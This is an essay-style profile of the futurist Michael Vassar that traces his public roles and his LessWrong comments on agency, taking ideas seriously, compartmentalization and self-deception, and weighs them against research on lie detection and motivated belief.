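# Michael Vassar on rationality, agency and self-deception

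## Who Michael Vassar is and where his views are recorded

Michael Vassar is an American futurist and entrepreneur. From early 2009 until January 2012 he was president of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He then co-founded MetaMed, a company that researched medical questions for paying clients. For years he also commented on two blogs about human reasoning, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, where readers associate him mostly with ideas about how other people think. He argued that very few people work out what their beliefs imply and then act on it, and that much of social life depends on hiding things, often from oneself. He has not set out these views systematically, so the record consists of many short comments, a few posts, and other people's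 accounts of talking to him.

### Public roles

In *Introducing Myself* (2009), a letter to MIRI's supporters, Vassar writes that he took a degree in biochemistry and an MBA, served with the Peace Corps in Kazakhstan, worked at the insurance firm Aon, and founded Sir Groovy, an online music licensing company. He had supported MIRI since its founding. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page, he raised a $200,000 challenge grant for MIRI in the summer of 2007, which a donor promises on condition that others also give. Vassar's letter says only that he played a major role in arranging the matching funds.

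In the letter, dated 16 February 2009, Vassar writes that he had been taking over the management for the last few weeks, so his presidency began in January or early February of that year. Edge's *Michael Vassar*, a short biography on a site that publishes essays by scientists and technologists, lists him as president until January 2012. The journalist Frank (2015) reports in *Come With Us If You Want to Live*, written for Harper's Magazine, that he stepped down early in 2012. He was therefore president for about three years.

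Some of Vassar's plans as president bear on his later reputation because he saw faulty reasoning as part of the institute's subject from the start. The letter describes the institute's annual conference (the Singularity Summit), its research on AI, and a software tool that staff were finishing. The tool would show people where their probability judgments about future technologies contradicted one another, so that they could settle on a consistent set. Vassar also suggested that future research might look at the biases that affect how people reason about AI.

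MetaMed applied the same concern to medicine. According to Frank, Vassar founded the company with Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, and with $500,000 from the investor Peter Thiel, and hired several young people who had learned to argue on LessWrong. Staff would search the medical literature on a client's problem, judge how far to trust each study, and combine the results. Prices ran from $25,000 for a literature review to a few hundred thousand dollars for a personalized study. Vassar, who was chief science officer, told Frank, "It's not really about medicine." He said the company could save a great many lives but mattered more as a signal that reason works.

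### Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and their vocabulary

Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 as a group blog about human rationality. Its main writers were the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of posts there on cognitive biases, probability, self-improvement and quantum mechanics, many of them parables and thought experiments. In February 2009, the month of Vassar's letter, he launched LessWrong as a separate community site built on those posts, which he called the Sequences. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog. The comments under Yudkowsky's posts moved with them, so LessWrong now includes comments Vassar wrote before the site existed.

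Writers on both sites used "rationality" in two senses. Epistemic rationality means forming accurate beliefs, as when a woman who wants to know her weight steps on the scale instead of going by how her clothes feel. Instrumental rationality means acting in ways that achieve one's goals, as when she picks a diet she will keep to over one that looks better on paper. A person can be good at the first and very bad at the second. Vassar drew a related distinction when another commenter raised the problem of convincing smart college students. Writing as michael_vassar, in *All of michael_vassar's Comments + Replies*, he named separate barriers to rationality, information and action, and advised working on rationality and action first and letting people find the information themselves.

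The standard of accuracy on these blogs was Bayes's theorem, a rule for changing one's confidence in a claim when new evidence arrives. In its simplest form:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

In one comment, Vassar writes that he took reports of psychic powers seriously as long as he thought that the scientific method defined rationality. After learning about Bayes, he noticed that the reports scientists turn up are the kind one would expect if the powers did not exist, while real powers should have produced something far more blatant. To illustrate with numbers that are not Vassar's, suppose that faint laboratory results are five times as likely in a world without psychic powers as in a world with them. Someone who began at odds of one to a million that the powers exist should then move to one to five million,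 even though the results look at first like support. Vassar did not think that anyone could follow Bayes' rule completely. An ideal Bayesian would have to see every logical consequence of their beliefs, and commenting as michael_vassar, he pointed out that humans lack this ability and so cannot avoid some stupid bets.

A bias, in this vocabulary, is a tendency to err repeatedly in the same direction, as when a commuter allows twenty minutes every morning for a drive that takes thirty. Errors that vary in direction, such as arriving sometimes early and sometimes late, are imprecision. Vassar used the idea of bias in a discussion of telling children about Santa Claus. Through confirmation bias, the habit of collecting evidence for what one already believes, a child who behaves well because Santa brings presents may start to notice other evidence that behaving well is good. By the time the child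 stops believing in Santa, the child has gathered enough of it to keep believing in good behaviour.

Compartmentalization means holding a belief without letting it affect one's actions or other beliefs. A nurse who knows how infections spread, but cooks at home without washing his hands, is applying his knowledge only at work. Signalling is behaviour whose function is to show others a quality or a loyalty. A student who takes a thick Russian novel to a café every week and reads only four pages is signalling, even if she sincerely believes that she goes there to read.

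Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps a listener needs before a conclusion makes sense. For example, someone who hears that a large tax refund is bad news may think it is a joke. He first has to see that the refund is his own money, that he lent it to the government for a year, and that the government paid him no interest. Vassar complained in one comment that nerds often say something true without bridging this distance, and predictably leave the listener with less accurate beliefs than a more patient speaker would. Several of his readers later made much the same complaint about him.

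### The accounts and the posts

Vassar's writing on LessWrong is spread over at least four accounts. His comments from Overcoming Bias are under michael_vassar and michael_vassar3. His main account, MichaelVassar, was active from about 2009 to 2013, which covers his whole presidency and the start of MetaMed. The comments under michael_vassar2 date from 2017 onward.

His subjects change between the first of these accounts and the last. As michael_vassar he argues about decision theory, psychic powers, and whether a minor harm to an enormous number of people could outweigh the torture of one. He more often writes about institutions as michael_vassar2, including why academic competition goes wrong, what tribalism is for, and how Foucault helps explain organisations that violate their own principles. Anyone who uses a remark from 2017 to explain one from 2008 is assuming that he held the same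 views for about a decade. That may be right, but he describes changing his mind on other things, so the assumption would need evidence in each case.

He did write standalone posts, at least on the later account. GreaterWrong (2017), an alternative way of browsing LessWrong, lists "The Just World Hypothesis", a short essay on the belief that people get what they deserve, in October 2017. The listing runs the account name and date together as "michael_vassar29 Oct 2017". This must mean michael_vassar2 on the 9th, not michael_vassar on the 29th, because the listing stops in the middle of the month and the entry is directly below others from 9 October. One commenter was not sure whether Vassar had posted the essay himself or someone else had posted it for him, though the account did go on to answer comments.

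The other post, *Clueless World vs. Loser World*, opens as a reply to "Different Worlds", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. GreaterWrong's index for the month dates that essay to 3 October 2017, so the post cannot be earlier. A commenter on the post refers to its author as "Michael" and explains that the title borrows its terms from "The Gervais Principle", a series of essays about office life by Venkatesh Rao. Rao uses "Clueless" and "Loser" as names for types of people in an organisation, not in their ordinary sense. In a reply in *All of michael_vassar2's Comments + Replies*, Zvi Mowshowitz, another LessWrong writer, compares the post under discussion with Vassar's "first main page post". This fits with there being two posts, though there could be more. Vassar also says in a comment that he will take up a point "in a new post", but it is not clear whether he meant either of these.

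In the 2009 letter, Vassar mentions two older pieces from outside LessWrong: an analysis of the risks of advanced molecular manufacturing, written with Robert Freitas, and the essay "Corporate Cornucopia", written for the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. He also mentions two recorded talks that are closer to his later themes, one on the political implications of different ideas of willpower and one on "decision theory for humans". He planned at the time to gather his relevant work on a single site.

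Vassar once hinted at why he wrote so little at length. Posting as michael_vassar, he told a commenter called Hopefully Anonymous that he would do what was being asked if he ever found the emotional resources it required, which in his case "seem unusually high". He said that addressing a large group took him a great deal of effort when most of its members would fail to "get it" whatever he did. The request is missing from the page, so the reply is weak evidence for why he wrote so little, but it does suggest that he found conversation with a few people easier.

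### How to read the comments

LessWrong collects each user's comments on a single page, which is the obvious place to look for Vassar's opinions, but these pages are easy to misread because they cut off long comments at a "read more" link. One comment by michael_vassar2 begins by observing that competition works well in an Amazon warehouse, where cheating is hard, and badly in the creation of knowledge, where cheating is easy. On the collected page, the comment stops mid-word while describing what the competition displaces, and up to that point it could be read as an ordinary point about incentives. The full text, on the profile page michael vassar2, makes a much stronger claim. Vassar writes that nobody is confused about the problem and that such bad incentives do not arise by accident. He says that some groups favour accurate shared information and others oppose it, and that those who oppose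 it have long been working without opposition.

The collected pages also print other people's replies between his comments, sometimes without a name. In one comment, michael_vassar defends academic fields that other commenters liked to mock, saying that thoughtful and honest people have put fairly novel ideas into the language of sociology, Freudianism and even Jung. The next paragraph, which begins "Speaking as someone currently being taught some Jung as fact" and calls the material BS, is by someone else. A reader who attributed both paragraphs to Vassar would think he was praising and ridiculing the same people.

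Even a comment that is complete and certainly Vassar's may have little content on its own. He often just agrees with someone else. For example, he tells a commenter called Grant that he agrees with everything in Grant's post except the last paragraph, so readers need Grant's post to learn what Vassar believed. At other times he sets out a view that may not be his. He prefaces his explanation of the Santa case with "some psychologists might say something like the following", so it would be a mistake to quote what follows as his settled opinion about children.

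The collected pages also omit dates, though the text sometimes helps to date a comment. In one imported comment, Vassar jokingly refers to himself when he says that SIAI has just hired a new president from a branch of the film industry, so the comment must come from around the beginning of 2009. Most comments contain no such clue, and only the original thread will show when he wrote them and what he was answering. The copy of his signed and dated 2009 letter on MIRI's site now has "MIRI" wherever he must have written the old name, so someone has edited it since.

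The best-known versions of Vassar's views are in posts by other people who had talked to him, such as "The Power of Agency" and "Taking Ideas Seriously". A direct quotation by a journalist like Frank is better evidence of Vassar's wording than a summary from memory, though Frank still chose which sentences to print. Much of the rest is less exact. In a LessWrong thread whose title misspells his name, *What Are Michael Vasser's Beliefs*, a user who had met him a few times in Berlin reports that he believes a strong "infowar" is going on and regards cybernetics as a tool of war. The user labels the central statement "Paraphrased" and is not sure whether Vassar used the word "cybernetics" at all. People who repeat the story can easily leave out those two cautions and so present the user's wording as a quotation from Vassar.

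## The claim that few people act as agents or follow ideas through

Vassar holds that very few people work out what their beliefs imply and then act on it. This view combines two claims, that most people do not choose what to do by asking what would get them what they want, and that most people who accept a new idea leave their other beliefs as they were. Luke Muehlhauser and Will Newsome, who had both talked with Vassar, set out these claims at more length than he did, but his own remarks differ from theirs in important ways.

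### Why humans are rarely agents

Muehlhauser, who later worked at the Singularity Institute, published "The Power of Agency" on LessWrong in 2011. He says some conversations with Vassar inspired it but does not say which ideas came from them, so the post is only a rough guide to what Vassar said.

Vassar uses "agent" to mean something that chooses its actions to fulfil its explicit desires as far as possible, given its explicit beliefs. For example, a man who wants to retire at sixty and believes his pension will fall short is acting as an agent if he works out how much he has to save each month and saves it, but not if he saves only what happens to be left in his account.

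Muehlhauser starts from the claim that people have no rational self underneath their biases, though they like to picture themselves as basically rational. He thinks the mind consists of mental shortcuts, evolved intuitions and unconscious learning, plus a small capacity for deliberate thought that people seldom use. On his account, a person usually decides unconsciously, becomes aware of an intention, and then makes up a reason for it. For example, a woman might buy a car because she likes its shape and sincerely tell her friends that she chose it for the mileage.

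Over days and weeks, he continues, behaviour comes from a jumble of evolved mechanisms, many badly suited to modern life. A taste for sugar helped people when ripe fruit was scarce, but it now works against someone trying to lose weight. So a person may be an agent when eating a piece of chocolate but hardly one in managing their health or career. Muehlhauser concludes that anyone who became a bit more of an agent would gain a great deal. His examples are Benjamin Franklin, Theodore Roosevelt, Bill Clinton and the self-help author Tim Ferriss.

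The step about unconscious decisions supports this conclusion less than it seems to. One commenter wrote that she had decided to swim for an hour three to five times a week and, to save money and calories, not to eat out. Choosing afresh every time would have exhausted her, so she turned both into habits and now barely has to think about them. She goes to the pool automatically, yet she still goes because of what she wants and believes. To show that people are not agents, one would therefore have to know how they formed their habits, not just that they act without thinking.

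Vassar was already writing about agency in early 2009. That February, Yudkowsky asked in a blog post why governments had not published plans for a financial collapse before one happened, and mentioned that he had been trying to keep quiet about the crisis. Vassar, evidently replying, pointed out that Yudkowsky had planned to say nothing himself, but dropped the plan when the pressure to talk was stronger than he expected. Vassar wrote that Yudkowsky had failed even with "the level of agency and unitary identity of a practiced human rationalist". He asked readers to imagine how much worse Yudkowsky would do if a new coalition of motives took control of him every four years, which is roughly the position of an elected government.

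Agency is a matter of degree here, and even someone who works at it may not have enough of it. Vassar adds a condition missing from Muehlhauser's definition, that a plan is useful only if the person who has to carry it out still wants what the person who made it wanted. The example is doubtful, though. Yudkowsky explained under the post that he had kept quiet because everyone was already talking and an amateur would probably get things wrong. He thought this post was probably an exception, partly because he had not seen anyone else make the point. An agent who adopts a rule for a reason should break it when the reason does not apply, but a person who had given in to temptation might offer the same explanation.

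In another comment, writing as michael_vassar, he remembers being "non-reflective" in first grade but not in second. In first grade he took commands as more or less binding, could not revise his explicit beliefs when he learned something new, and did not ask himself why he was doing things. He may have thought many adults were something like his first-grade self, but he does not make the comparison. Years later, as michael_vassar2, he called it obvious that raccoons and crows engage in deliberate thought, so he did not consider it rare. Presumably he thought people seldom apply it to the larger course of their lives.

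Some of Muehlhauser's readers thought he promised too much. One commenter, Mitchell Porter, objected that getting to the top also takes a willingness to lie to people, use them and betray them, and that most achievement requires expertise in a particular field. Muehlhauser rejected the first point and accepted the second, adding that an agent could set out to acquire the expertise. Another commenter noted that fashion, persuasion and body language depend heavily on intuition, and that autistic people, who often have less access to those intuitions, tend to find these skills harder to learn. Muehlhauser answered that people could still improve such skills a great deal by working at them deliberately.

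A bigger weakness is his choice of examples. One reader asked how Franklin and the others had behaved more like agents than most people do, which the post does not explain. Muehlhauser also leaves out people who planned just as carefully and failed, so his examples cannot show how much of the four men's success came from agency rather than luck. A reader who came back to the post later compared it to a Marlboro advertisement and guessed that for every person it inspired, ten others would be slightly worse off because they had one more standard they could not meet. Still, the claim that agency is rare is much more believable than the claim that a little more of it would make someone a historical figure.

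### One person in three thousand

In a conversation with Frank in the summer of 2013, Vassar estimated how rare such people are. Both had been at a party after a workshop held by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches people to reason better. Its president, Julia Galef, had told the participants to aim at becoming "agent-y", since perfect rationality was out of reach. Frank asked Vassar whether these people were really going to save the world. Vassar told him to imagine a set of skills that everybody has, according to one myth, or that 10 percent of people have, according to a cynical myth. In reality, he said, the skills have been "wiped out in all but about one person in three thousand".

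In a country of 300 million people, a little smaller than the United States, 10 percent is 30 million and one in three thousand is 100,000. Even the cynic's estimate is therefore 300 times too high. If the 100,000 were spread evenly, about seven in ten schools with a thousand pupils would have none.

Frank reports no evidence for the figure, and Vassar did not say exactly what the skills were, though the rest of the conversation gives some idea. He hoped that the young people who would soon be running things would develop "cultural strengths like argument and reason". He complained that the Occupy protesters had no goals and no theory of how the world is. At CFAR, he said, people changed their minds and then their behaviour because of things they had said and heard. Together, these remarks sound close to Muehlhauser's agent, who has explicit goals and beliefs and acts on them. But that is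 an inference, and without a definition of the skills nobody could test whether one person in three thousand has them or one in thirty.

Vassar's phrase "wiped out" also suggests that people once had these skills and that something destroyed them. This differs from Muehlhauser's explanation that people are poor agents because of how their brains evolved, which would mean they were no better at it in 800 or 1800. If Vassar is right, the cause of the loss matters, and his views on concealment offer a possible answer.

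A Google scientist at the workshop, who shared a room with Frank, doubted that the participants were the rare exceptions. The scientist called them the nicest people anyone could meet, then asked, "If they were effective, rational people, would they be here?"

People who believe that almost everyone else lacks agency may start to look down on them. In a LessWrong discussion about which people come across as agents, a commenter complained that readers were confusing their picture of other people's minds with the minds themselves. A devout Mormon who spends two years abroad as a missionary looks like an agent to people who share his beliefs and like a product of his upbringing to people who do not. Similarly, a roommate who leaves the dishes dirty may not care about clean dishes. The blogger who had mentioned the roommate replied that the roommate did care. She nagged others about the dishes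 and had said she wanted to be the sort of person who just washed them.

That reply shows that testing the claim requires finding out what people want and then checking whether they act on it. An agent acts on their own desires, so failing to do what an observer would do in their place doesn't prove that someone lacks agency. The blogger had checked one roommate this way. Vassar's figure would require checking thousands of strangers, and Frank gives no indication that anyone had tried.

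A low opinion of other people can also affect whom one tries to persuade. One LessWrong user understood Vassar to believe that if off-putting remarks by Yudkowsky stopped people from thinking about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), those people were too irrational to be useful on the subject. This account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, Vassar was willing to dismiss potential donors and researchers because they disliked Yudkowsky.

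### Following an idea through

Will Newsome's *Taking Ideas Seriously* (2010) gives a fuller account of the claim about belief. He defines taking an idea seriously as changing a belief and then accurately and completely updating the web of beliefs around it. He compares this web to a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each belief to those that depend on it, so that a change in one leads to calculated changes in the others.

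Suppose a woman thinks that there is a 10 percent chance that her house has lead pipes. She puts the chance of unsafe tap water at 60 percent if the pipes are lead and at 2 percent if they are not. Her overall estimate that the water is unsafe is then:

(0.10 × 0.60) + (0.90 × 0.02) = 0.078

That is about 8 percent, and she decides not to bother with a filter. Then a plumber opens up a wall and finds lead. Her estimate for the water should go straight to 60 percent, and she should reconsider the filter. She should also be less sure that the roof is sound, because the surveyor who told her so also told her that the pipes were copper. Someone who compartmentalizes would tell a friend about the lead pipes and still drink the tap water.

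Newsome's best example is losing one's religion, after which a person has to rethink many other beliefs. He holds up Yudkowsky and Vassar as models and says they share a drive to work out what their beliefs imply. When Yudkowsky first read about the Singularity, the idea that machines will one day improve themselves far beyond human intelligence, he saw at once that it affected everything else he believed. Newsome says he himself would have thought it was neat and gone off to study string theory.

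Muehlhauser has described a similar experience. After reading a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good about machines that design better machines, he began writing for LessWrong, quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley, where the Singularity Institute hired him. Newsome told him that he seemed to have two copies of the gene for taking ideas seriously.

Commenting as michael_vassar, Vassar gives an example of his own. He says that learning about Bayes's theorem made him stop taking reports of psychic powers seriously, and that it also changed how he sorted possibilities in general. He had come to put psychic powers in a loose category of things that would mean everything he knew was wrong. Afterwards he split up the category and put psychic powers with the most extreme possibilities, in which reasoning itself is a mistake.

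Vassar counted action as a separate barrier, so he did not assume that better beliefs would lead to better actions. On his view, the woman with the lead pipes could work everything out correctly and still never buy the filter. In describing an ideal person whose every action is in line with every belief, Newsome separates belief from action less sharply than Vassar does.

Vassar also warned against jumping from a belief to a dramatic action. He told one commenter that maximizing utility, or choosing whatever has the best expected results, would very likely lead to surprising actions, though not to "whatever salient actions you wish to justify". He said that the right actions were specific ones that people had to discover, and that the commenter needed to stop reasoning with "rough verbal approximations of the math". For example, a student convinced that a charity saves many lives may feel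 that she should give it her entire savings of $3,000. But if she needs the money for her last term's fees, and a degree would let her give $2,000 more every year for twenty years, then keeping her savings is worth $40,000 to the charity.

In another early comment, Vassar says that he had put substantial effort into planning for an economic collapse but ignored most futuristic disasters because there was no practical way to plan for them. His advice to others could be bolder. At the CFAR party, according to Frank, he advised an actuary to use the $100,000 he had in the bank to become a professional poker player, then join the professional circuit for the card game Magic: The Gathering, and eventually open the first Costco in Northern Europe. Frank only summarizes the advice and mentions no calculation behind it.

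In a comment from 2017 or later, written as michael_vassar2, Vassar recommends something less drastic. He worries that readers will not take another writer's post literally, and says that if they did, and then listed the exceptions, revealing patterns would appear. The same method can be applied to his remark to Frank that people changing their minds and behaviour through conversation, as they did at CFAR, "never happens anywhere else". Taken literally, and not just as a complaint that most conversations are disappointing, the remark has obvious exceptions. Patients give up smoking after talking to a doctor, and engineers drop a design when a colleague finds a fault in it. In both cases the person will suffer the consequences of being wrong. This suggests a narrower and more plausible claim, that conversation seldom changes people's minds when their mistakes have little effect on them. If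 that is right, what Vassar saw as a lack of skill may partly be a lack of incentive.

### Why people keep their beliefs apart

The main objection to taking ideas seriously is that keeping beliefs in separate mental compartments limits the damage from a mistake in one of them. A commenter under Newsome's post compared these to the compartments of a warship. His example was *Darwin's Black Box*, in which a biochemist argues that the molecular machinery of life could not have evolved gradually. The commenter thought the arguments were easy to refute and that the biochemist made them because he let his religion into his science. He argued that the biochemist would have avoided a gross professional error if he had kept his faith separate, as many religious scientists do.

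Other commenters found problems with the comparison. One pointed out that a ship with compartments is a bad idea if small holes are common and nobody repairs them as long as only one compartment floods. Another observed that the biochemist's faith influenced his science but his science did not influence his faith. On this view, he still kept his beliefs too separate. The advice to isolate bad ideas is also of little use to someone who cannot yet tell which ones are bad. The commenter who made the warship comparison counted the Singularity among the harmful mistakes, while Newsome's example of good thinking is that Yudkowsky let the same idea change everything.

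Scott Alexander's objection in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* avoids this difficulty because it is about people's ability to judge arguments at all. He describes a high school dropout whom any politician, crooked businessman or smooth-talking partner could argue into anything. She protects herself by refusing to let anyone convince her of a belief that sounds weird, and Alexander thinks she is right. He calls dropping this defence a terrible idea for 99 percent of people, 99 percent of the time. He and Vassar agree that most people do not follow arguments where they lead, but disagree about whether most people would be better off if they did.

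Arithmetic supports Alexander here. Suppose an argument has seven steps, each with a 90 percent chance of being right given the steps before it. The chance that all seven are right is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 percent. A person who updated accurately would end up roughly undecided. Someone who finds each step convincing but doesn't multiply the probabilities will feel sure of the conclusion, and may rearrange their life around it. A LessWrong commenter in a later discussion suggested quick feedback as a safeguard. A person who replaces a night's sleep with several short naps will soon notice if it isn't working, but one who bases a career on a prediction about the distant future may not find out for decades whether it was right.

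Newsome himself warned that taking certain ideas seriously can harm a person's mental health, and that ignorance is sometimes more useful. He has since added a line at the top of the post saying he no longer endorses it. When a reader asked why, another reader pointed to a March 2012 post called "Posts I repent of". The added line does not show whether he gave up the ideal or only his way of urging it on people.

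More recent writers have worried that taking ideas seriously can lead to violence. *Taking Ideas Seriously (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, a post about the movement that tries to do as much good as possible by careful reasoning, partly blames the practice for the violence of the Zizians, an extremist splinter group linked to eight deaths. The ideas they took seriously, according to the post, included a decision theory under which they should always escalate in response to threats, even from the law. The author still considers the practice admirable, but suggests precautions such as moral uncertainty, which means allowing for the chance that one's own moral theory is wrong.

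*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, published on 12 February 2026, links to Newsome's post and treats fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. It lists certainty about facts and morals, extreme tribalism and a willingness to use any means as common features of the most destructive ideologies. Newsome's definition does not require certainty. Someone who reached a conclusion with 48 percent confidence, and let it affect their other beliefs only to that extent, would have little reason to become a fanatic. But Newsome does ask for complete updating, and Vassar had already written that humans cannot see all the logical consequences of their beliefs. So even the people Newsome took as models could follow an idea only part of the way, and they would not always know which consequences they had missed.

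## Self-deception and the concealment of truth

People may also miss what follows from their beliefs because doing so suits them. A common evolutionary explanation is that people fool themselves to fool others better. Vassar challenged this explanation in an early comment. From about 2017 he wrote more about groups that gain when other people lack accurate information.

### Does believing a lie make it more convincing?

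The biologist Robert Trivers proposed an evolutionary explanation for self-deception in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. People who lie knowingly tend to give themselves away, for instance by sounding tense, and listeners stop trusting them. People who believe what they are saying don't show these signs, so natural selection should favour hiding some facts and motives from oneself. On this theory, a man selling a car with a failing gearbox does best if he has convinced himself that the noise it makes is harmless.

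Writing on Overcoming Bias as michael_vassar, Vassar asked Yudkowsky and Hanson for evidence that "we can more persuasively argue, for what we honestly believe". He had the impression that evolutionary psychologists had widely assumed this, but that research on deception had "fairly soundly refuted" it, because the large majority of people "detect lies at about chance".

Vassar questioned the argument's assumption that listeners can detect lies. Liars may well sound tense, but if buyers cannot tell, the car seller gains nothing by believing his own story. Vassar added that learning to detect lies seems to take about as much effort as learning to evade detection. If so, liars could keep up with better listeners by practising, without believing anything false. He questioned only this explanation for self-deception and did not deny that people deceive themselves.

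He was nearly right about lie detection. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying, without special aids or training. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They correctly identified 61 percent of true statements but only 47 percent of lies.

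These figures allow a rough estimate of the advantage Trivers had in mind. If a self-deceived speaker seems exactly like a truthful one, listeners will believe him 61 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for a knowing liar. A seller who makes $1,000 from each buyer he convinces would then earn an average of $80 more per attempt by believing his own lie. The extra money is worth having if the false belief does him no other harm, but not if it leads him to buy the same model for his family. Natural selection can work on small advantages, so detection rates close to chance do not refute Trivers.

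Vassar also called the skill of detecting lies fairly rare, and it may be rarer than he thought. In a 2008 analysis of 247 samples, Bond and DePaulo found that people hardly differ in how well they catch strangers lying, and that the best judges' scores were no higher than luck would produce. People differed more in how easily others caught them lying. This helps Vassar's argument, since good liars may have no expert listeners to fear, and self-deception would then be most useful to people who lie badly.

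William von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception*, answered that laboratory studies underestimate how often people catch liars. The liar in such a study is usually a stranger with little to lose, and the judge usually cannot ask questions. A wife who suspects her husband has lost money at cards can ask where he was, and ask again next week. Von Hippel and Trivers also described two benefits that self-deception would have even if listeners could never detect lies. It spares people the effort of keeping both the truth and the false version in mind. It also reduces punishment when the falsehood is discovered, because people punish an honest mistake less than a deliberate lie. A seller who sincerely thought the gearbox was sound may keep his customer's goodwill after it fails.

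About a decade later, Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele's *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019) provided evidence of the kind Vassar had asked for. The paper reports two experiments with 688 people in total. The experimenters gave participants a difficult test, then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Those participants privately became more overconfident about their results than the control group. The experimenters also gave participants partly random feedback, and those whose confidence rose by chance were more persuasive in the conversations that followed.

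The second result matters more for Vassar's question. Participants who received discouraging feedback also had a reason to look confident and could have bluffed, but evidently not well enough to do as well as the others. This can happen even if listeners are bad at detecting lies, as long as they respond to confidence.

Later studies support the first result more firmly than the second. In *Strategically Delusional*, Solda, Ke and colleagues (2020) again found that people overrate their performance when they expect to persuade others, but found only suggestive evidence that this made them more persuasive. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. Debaters came to believe more in whichever side they had drawn. The effect was smaller than in the laboratory, but it persisted after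 an hour of argument and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger. So Vassar was right to ask for evidence but too quick to call the idea refuted.

### Motives in the early comments

Writing as michael_vassar, Vassar said that nerds state truths without bridging the inferential distance mainly because of "the self-righteous feeling they get from telling the truth" and their indignation when people they look down on fail to understand. A doctor, for example, might tell a frightened patient that his test "has a low positive predictive value" and sigh at his blank look. She may believe she is trying to inform him when her motive is the pleasure of being right. That would be self-deception, though Vassar does not say whether the nerds he has in mind know their own motive.

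A simpler explanation is that speakers misjudge how far their listeners are from understanding them. In a 1990 experiment at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythms of well-known songs. The tappers predicted that listeners would name the song half the time, but listeners named only 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the melody in their heads and could not imagine the taps without it, and their mistake involved no self-righteousness. Vassar's account fits better when someone keeps giving an explanation after watching it fail many times.

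He disliked the opposite approach too. In another early comment, he wrote that most popular self-help books can seem "DEEPLY cynical" to a nerdy person like himself. He summed up Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People* as advice to flatter people and manipulate their emotions instead of reasoning with them, though he allowed that how cynical this is depends on how much one values success. The summary is a little unfair, since Carnegie condemns flattery and tells readers to give sincere appreciation. But a reader who tries to sincerely admire his boss in order to help his career is doing something close to what Trivers described.

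A few comments later on LessWrong, an unnamed commenter says that ulterior motives, conscious or not, used to spoil their day more than they do now. The commenter could be Vassar, but may well be someone replying to him.

Vassar told a commenter that he generally tried not to identify as an atheist, or as a transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to extend human abilities), except to people he expected to react well. He also objected on principle to any group identity that is supposed to rest on belief. He concealed his views from some people without deceiving himself, because he knew what he thought.

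### Law, tools and the inner judge

In the later comments, Vassar connects concealment with how people think about reasoning, using terms from Yudkowsky's post *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018). A toolbox-thinker collects many methods, chooses one to suit the situation, and distrusts anyone who talks of a single best way. A law-thinker holds that some facts about good reasoning are true whether or not anyone can use them.

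Yudkowsky's main example is a maze. It has a shortest path, even if a walker at a junction cannot tell which turn is on it. Someone with a poor memory may do best to keep their left hand on the wall, which works in many mazes but often takes longer. If they know that a shortest path exists, they know they could do better and might make a map. LessWrong's *Law thinking* similarly compares laws of reasoning to physics and practical methods to engineering. Yudkowsky treats Bayes's theorem as a law of this kind. Whatever statistical method someone prefers, they cannot get more evidence out of an observation than its likelihood ratio (the fraction in brackets in the formula for changing one's odds) allows.

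Commenting on the post as michael_vassar2, Vassar writes that underneath "Tool Thinking" is a belief "that there are things about thinking that need to be concealed". In "Law Thinking", he writes, "every truth reveals every other truth", so concealment is impossible in theory and impractical in the long term. Suppose a bookkeeper steals $500 from a shop and changes the sales record to hide it. The record no longer matches the stock count, and if she changes the count too, the count no longer matches the supplier's invoices. An owner who assumes that all the records must fit together will eventually catch her, so she is safer with an owner who treats each record as a separate form to fill in. Vassar concludes that people who need to conceal things have a reason "to oppose the possibility of inference".

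The bookkeeper's incentive is real, but the claim about theory is too strong. If an observation is equally likely whether a claim is true or false, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change anyone's mind. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that some encrypted messages have this property. If the key is random, secret, at least as long as the message and never reused, an eavesdropper learns nothing about what the message says. Law-thinking is therefore compatible with perfect concealment. Vassar's weaker claim, that concealment is hard to keep up for long, is more plausible for secrets that affect as many other records as the bookkeeper's does.

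A user called Paul5 objected that people usually choose their mental tools for reasons too complex to communicate, because they have picked up a huge number of small, overlapping patterns, some of them hard to put into words. He granted that people sometimes hide why they chose one tool over another, especially in debates about ethics. One way to tell the two cases apart is to see whether the person will let others check the results, since a refusal gives more cause for suspicion. For example, a nurse who cannot explain how she knows a patient is about to get worse can still let a colleague count how often she is right.

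Vassar also said he was pretty certain he could pass an Ideological Turing Test for both kinds of thinking, meaning he could describe each one so well that its supporters would take him for one of them. But he added that toolbox-thinkers will generally oppose an accurate account of their own beliefs. This makes his claim very hard to test, because a toolbox-thinker who rejects it seems to confirm it. Yudkowsky, who was less sure of passing the toolbox side of the test, suggested a more ordinary motive for their suspicion, which is that they may fear people who imagine a perfect method will start to confuse it with the method they already use.

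Vassar still did not condemn all lying. In another comment, apparently to Yudkowsky, he recalled an older rule, roughly that one should lie to someone only if one would also feel good about slashing their tyres. He thought this rule already solved the standard problems for Kant's ban on lying, such as whether to tell a murderer where his victim is hiding. A user called Hazard pointed out that under this rule even a friend has to worry that the speaker secretly counts them as an enemy, and so can never fully trust what the speaker says.

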